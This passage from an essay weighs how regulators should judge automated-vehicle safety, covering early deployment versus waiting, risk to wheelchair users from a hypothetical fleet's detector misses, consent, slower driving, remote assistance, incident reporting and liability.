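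After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo compared its car with an attentive driver, and Koopman objected that an attentive driver isn't always a careful one. A standard based only on reaction time would favor cars that brake quickly, even if they had been going too fast beforehand.

### Deploy early or wait?

If automated cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to more road deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017) tested this argument for RAND in *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled US road deaths under a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

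Most of that benefit depends on the cars becoming much safer over time, and on early deployment speeding up that improvement. If cars that were 10% safer drove 10% of American miles, they would prevent about 1% of roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, or 400. If Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling applies, driving more miles will improve the cars slowly, and the case for early deployment is weaker.

A regulator would also have to know that the cars are 10% safer. The earlier RAND figures imply that proving this for deaths would take around 50 billion miles of driving. In practice, the policy Kalra and Groves favour would mean allowing cars that are probably safer, with a real chance that they are not. That can still be the right choice, but it calls for a small fleet at first and a way to withdraw it.

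Koopman and the law professor William Widen raise a different objection in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They argue that a net reduction in harm isn't enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe, and that a company also shouldn't shift risk onto vulnerable people or let its cars drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman complains that supporters answer reports of robotaxi mistakes by saying the cars save lives. He regards a potentially severe mistake as a safety issue even if nobody is hurt, because luck won't keep preventing injuries as fleets grow.

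Both arguments apply to the invented fleet. If the company needed six months to fix its detector and a regulator took all its cars off the road until then, human drivers would replace them and kill 50 pedestrians, compared with the 25 the fleet would have killed. One fewer wheelchair user would die, but 26 more people on foot would. With those numbers, a complete suspension is very hard to defend.

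But the RAND argument only compares early deployment with waiting, so it doesn't justify leaving the fault in place. It also relies on the cars improving, which is a reason to fix the fault. Koopman's objection can be met without a complete suspension. The regulator could set a deadline for the repair and, until then, make the cars drive more slowly near hospitals and care homes and stop the fleet from growing. This would keep most of the benefit while reducing the extra risk to wheelchair users.

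The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows the fleet halves deaths. Suspension is much easier to justify when the fault is certain but the overall benefit is not, as with a new company whose vehicles have driven few miles.

### Risk without consent

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, people crossing the street don't choose to take on its risks, and many would refuse if asked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites a Gallup poll in which only 13% of Americans considered automated vehicles the safest option on the road.

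Pedestrians never consented to the risk from human drivers either, so a lack of consent can't by itself count against automated cars. If the cars halve everyone's risk, it's hard to see how a pedestrian could reasonably object. Someone who didn't know whether they would ever need a wheelchair might accept even the invented fleet, because it would halve their overall chance of being killed. Someone who already uses a wheelchair has no such reason, because their risk doubles so that other people's can fall. They may not even be able to ride in the cars if the doors don't fit a wheelchair.

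Residents can consent collectively through local government. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a Washington, DC, bill that would cap the number of automated vehicles at 800 and require access for disabled people. Councilmember Charles Allen, who wrote the bill, says its guiding principle is safety, "in particular for pedestrians". The draft SELF DRIVE Act would limit such control by barring states and cities from regulating vehicles that have a safety case on file with NHTSA. Manufacturers reasonably object to fifty sets of rules, but self-certified safety cases would be a poor substitute for local consent.

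A vote doesn't fully solve the problem, because most voters don't use wheelchairs and might accept the fleet. Protecting a small group requires a rule about groups, like the one in the British draft.

### Managing the risk that remains

Slowing down is the most dependable way to reduce harm from misses, because it works whatever the detector has failed to find. If a person could step out at a distance d, the highest speed at which a car can still stop is

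v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

where t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car can travel at 23 mph if people could appear 10 metres ahead, but only 15 mph if they could appear 5 metres ahead. Driving 200 metres past parked cars takes 18 seconds at 25 mph and 30 seconds at 15 mph. A delay of 12 seconds outside a school is a small price, but the same delay on every street would make trips much longer. One respondent to the British consultation warned that drivers stuck behind an overly cautious car may become more aggressive.

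If the hypothetical fleet slowed down, its detector would have more frames in which to find wheelchairs, and any collisions would do less harm, but the detector could still miss wheelchairs.

**Limiting where and when a car drives** works well if misses are concentrated in conditions such as heavy rain or unlit roads. The British draft requires cars to recognise these limits and have a plan for when they might exceed them, so a car must also detect when the rain has become too heavy. Limits are much less useful when misses are concentrated in a group of people, such as wheelchair users, who go almost everywhere that other pedestrians go. A company that kept its cars out of the places wheelchair users visit most would also deny them the service.

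Remote assistance helps with unusual situations that leave time to think. Koopman gives four conditions for it to be safe:

- The car has to know when to ask for help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, because the car often can't correct them.

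When a car misses a pedestrian, the first condition isn't met, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the unfamiliar cases where they most need help. Even if the car did ask for help, it would usually run out of time. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, while a car about to hit someone has one or two seconds. Remote staff are more useful once the car has stopped, for example to check whether someone is underneath before it moves. But they can be overwhelmed if a power cut makes hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

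Regulators need incident reports to learn which of these measures work. NHTSA is seeking approval to collect crash reports on automated vehicles for another three years, with "streamlined" requirements that it says focus on critical safety information. The UN rules require cars to record safety data, and Britain's transport secretary will have to publish a yearly assessment of how automated vehicles perform. All this will reveal a fault like the invented fleet's only if the reports record whether the victim used a wheelchair, and reports of near misses would help even more.

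Liability gives companies a financial reason to fix faults that regulators haven't found. Under a 2018 British law, if an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. American victims generally have to sue under state law. If they claim the product was defective, they may have to show that a safer design was feasible, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's software. Widen and Koopman have proposed holding the computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The family of a wheelchair user killed on a crosswalk in daylight would then need to show only that a careful driver would have stopped.

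Damages don't protect everyone equally, though. American courts often base part of an award on the victim's lost earnings, so a company may pay less for killing a retired person or someone too disabled to work than for killing a well-paid worker. Liability therefore gives companies the least financial incentive to protect some of the people detectors are most likely to miss.
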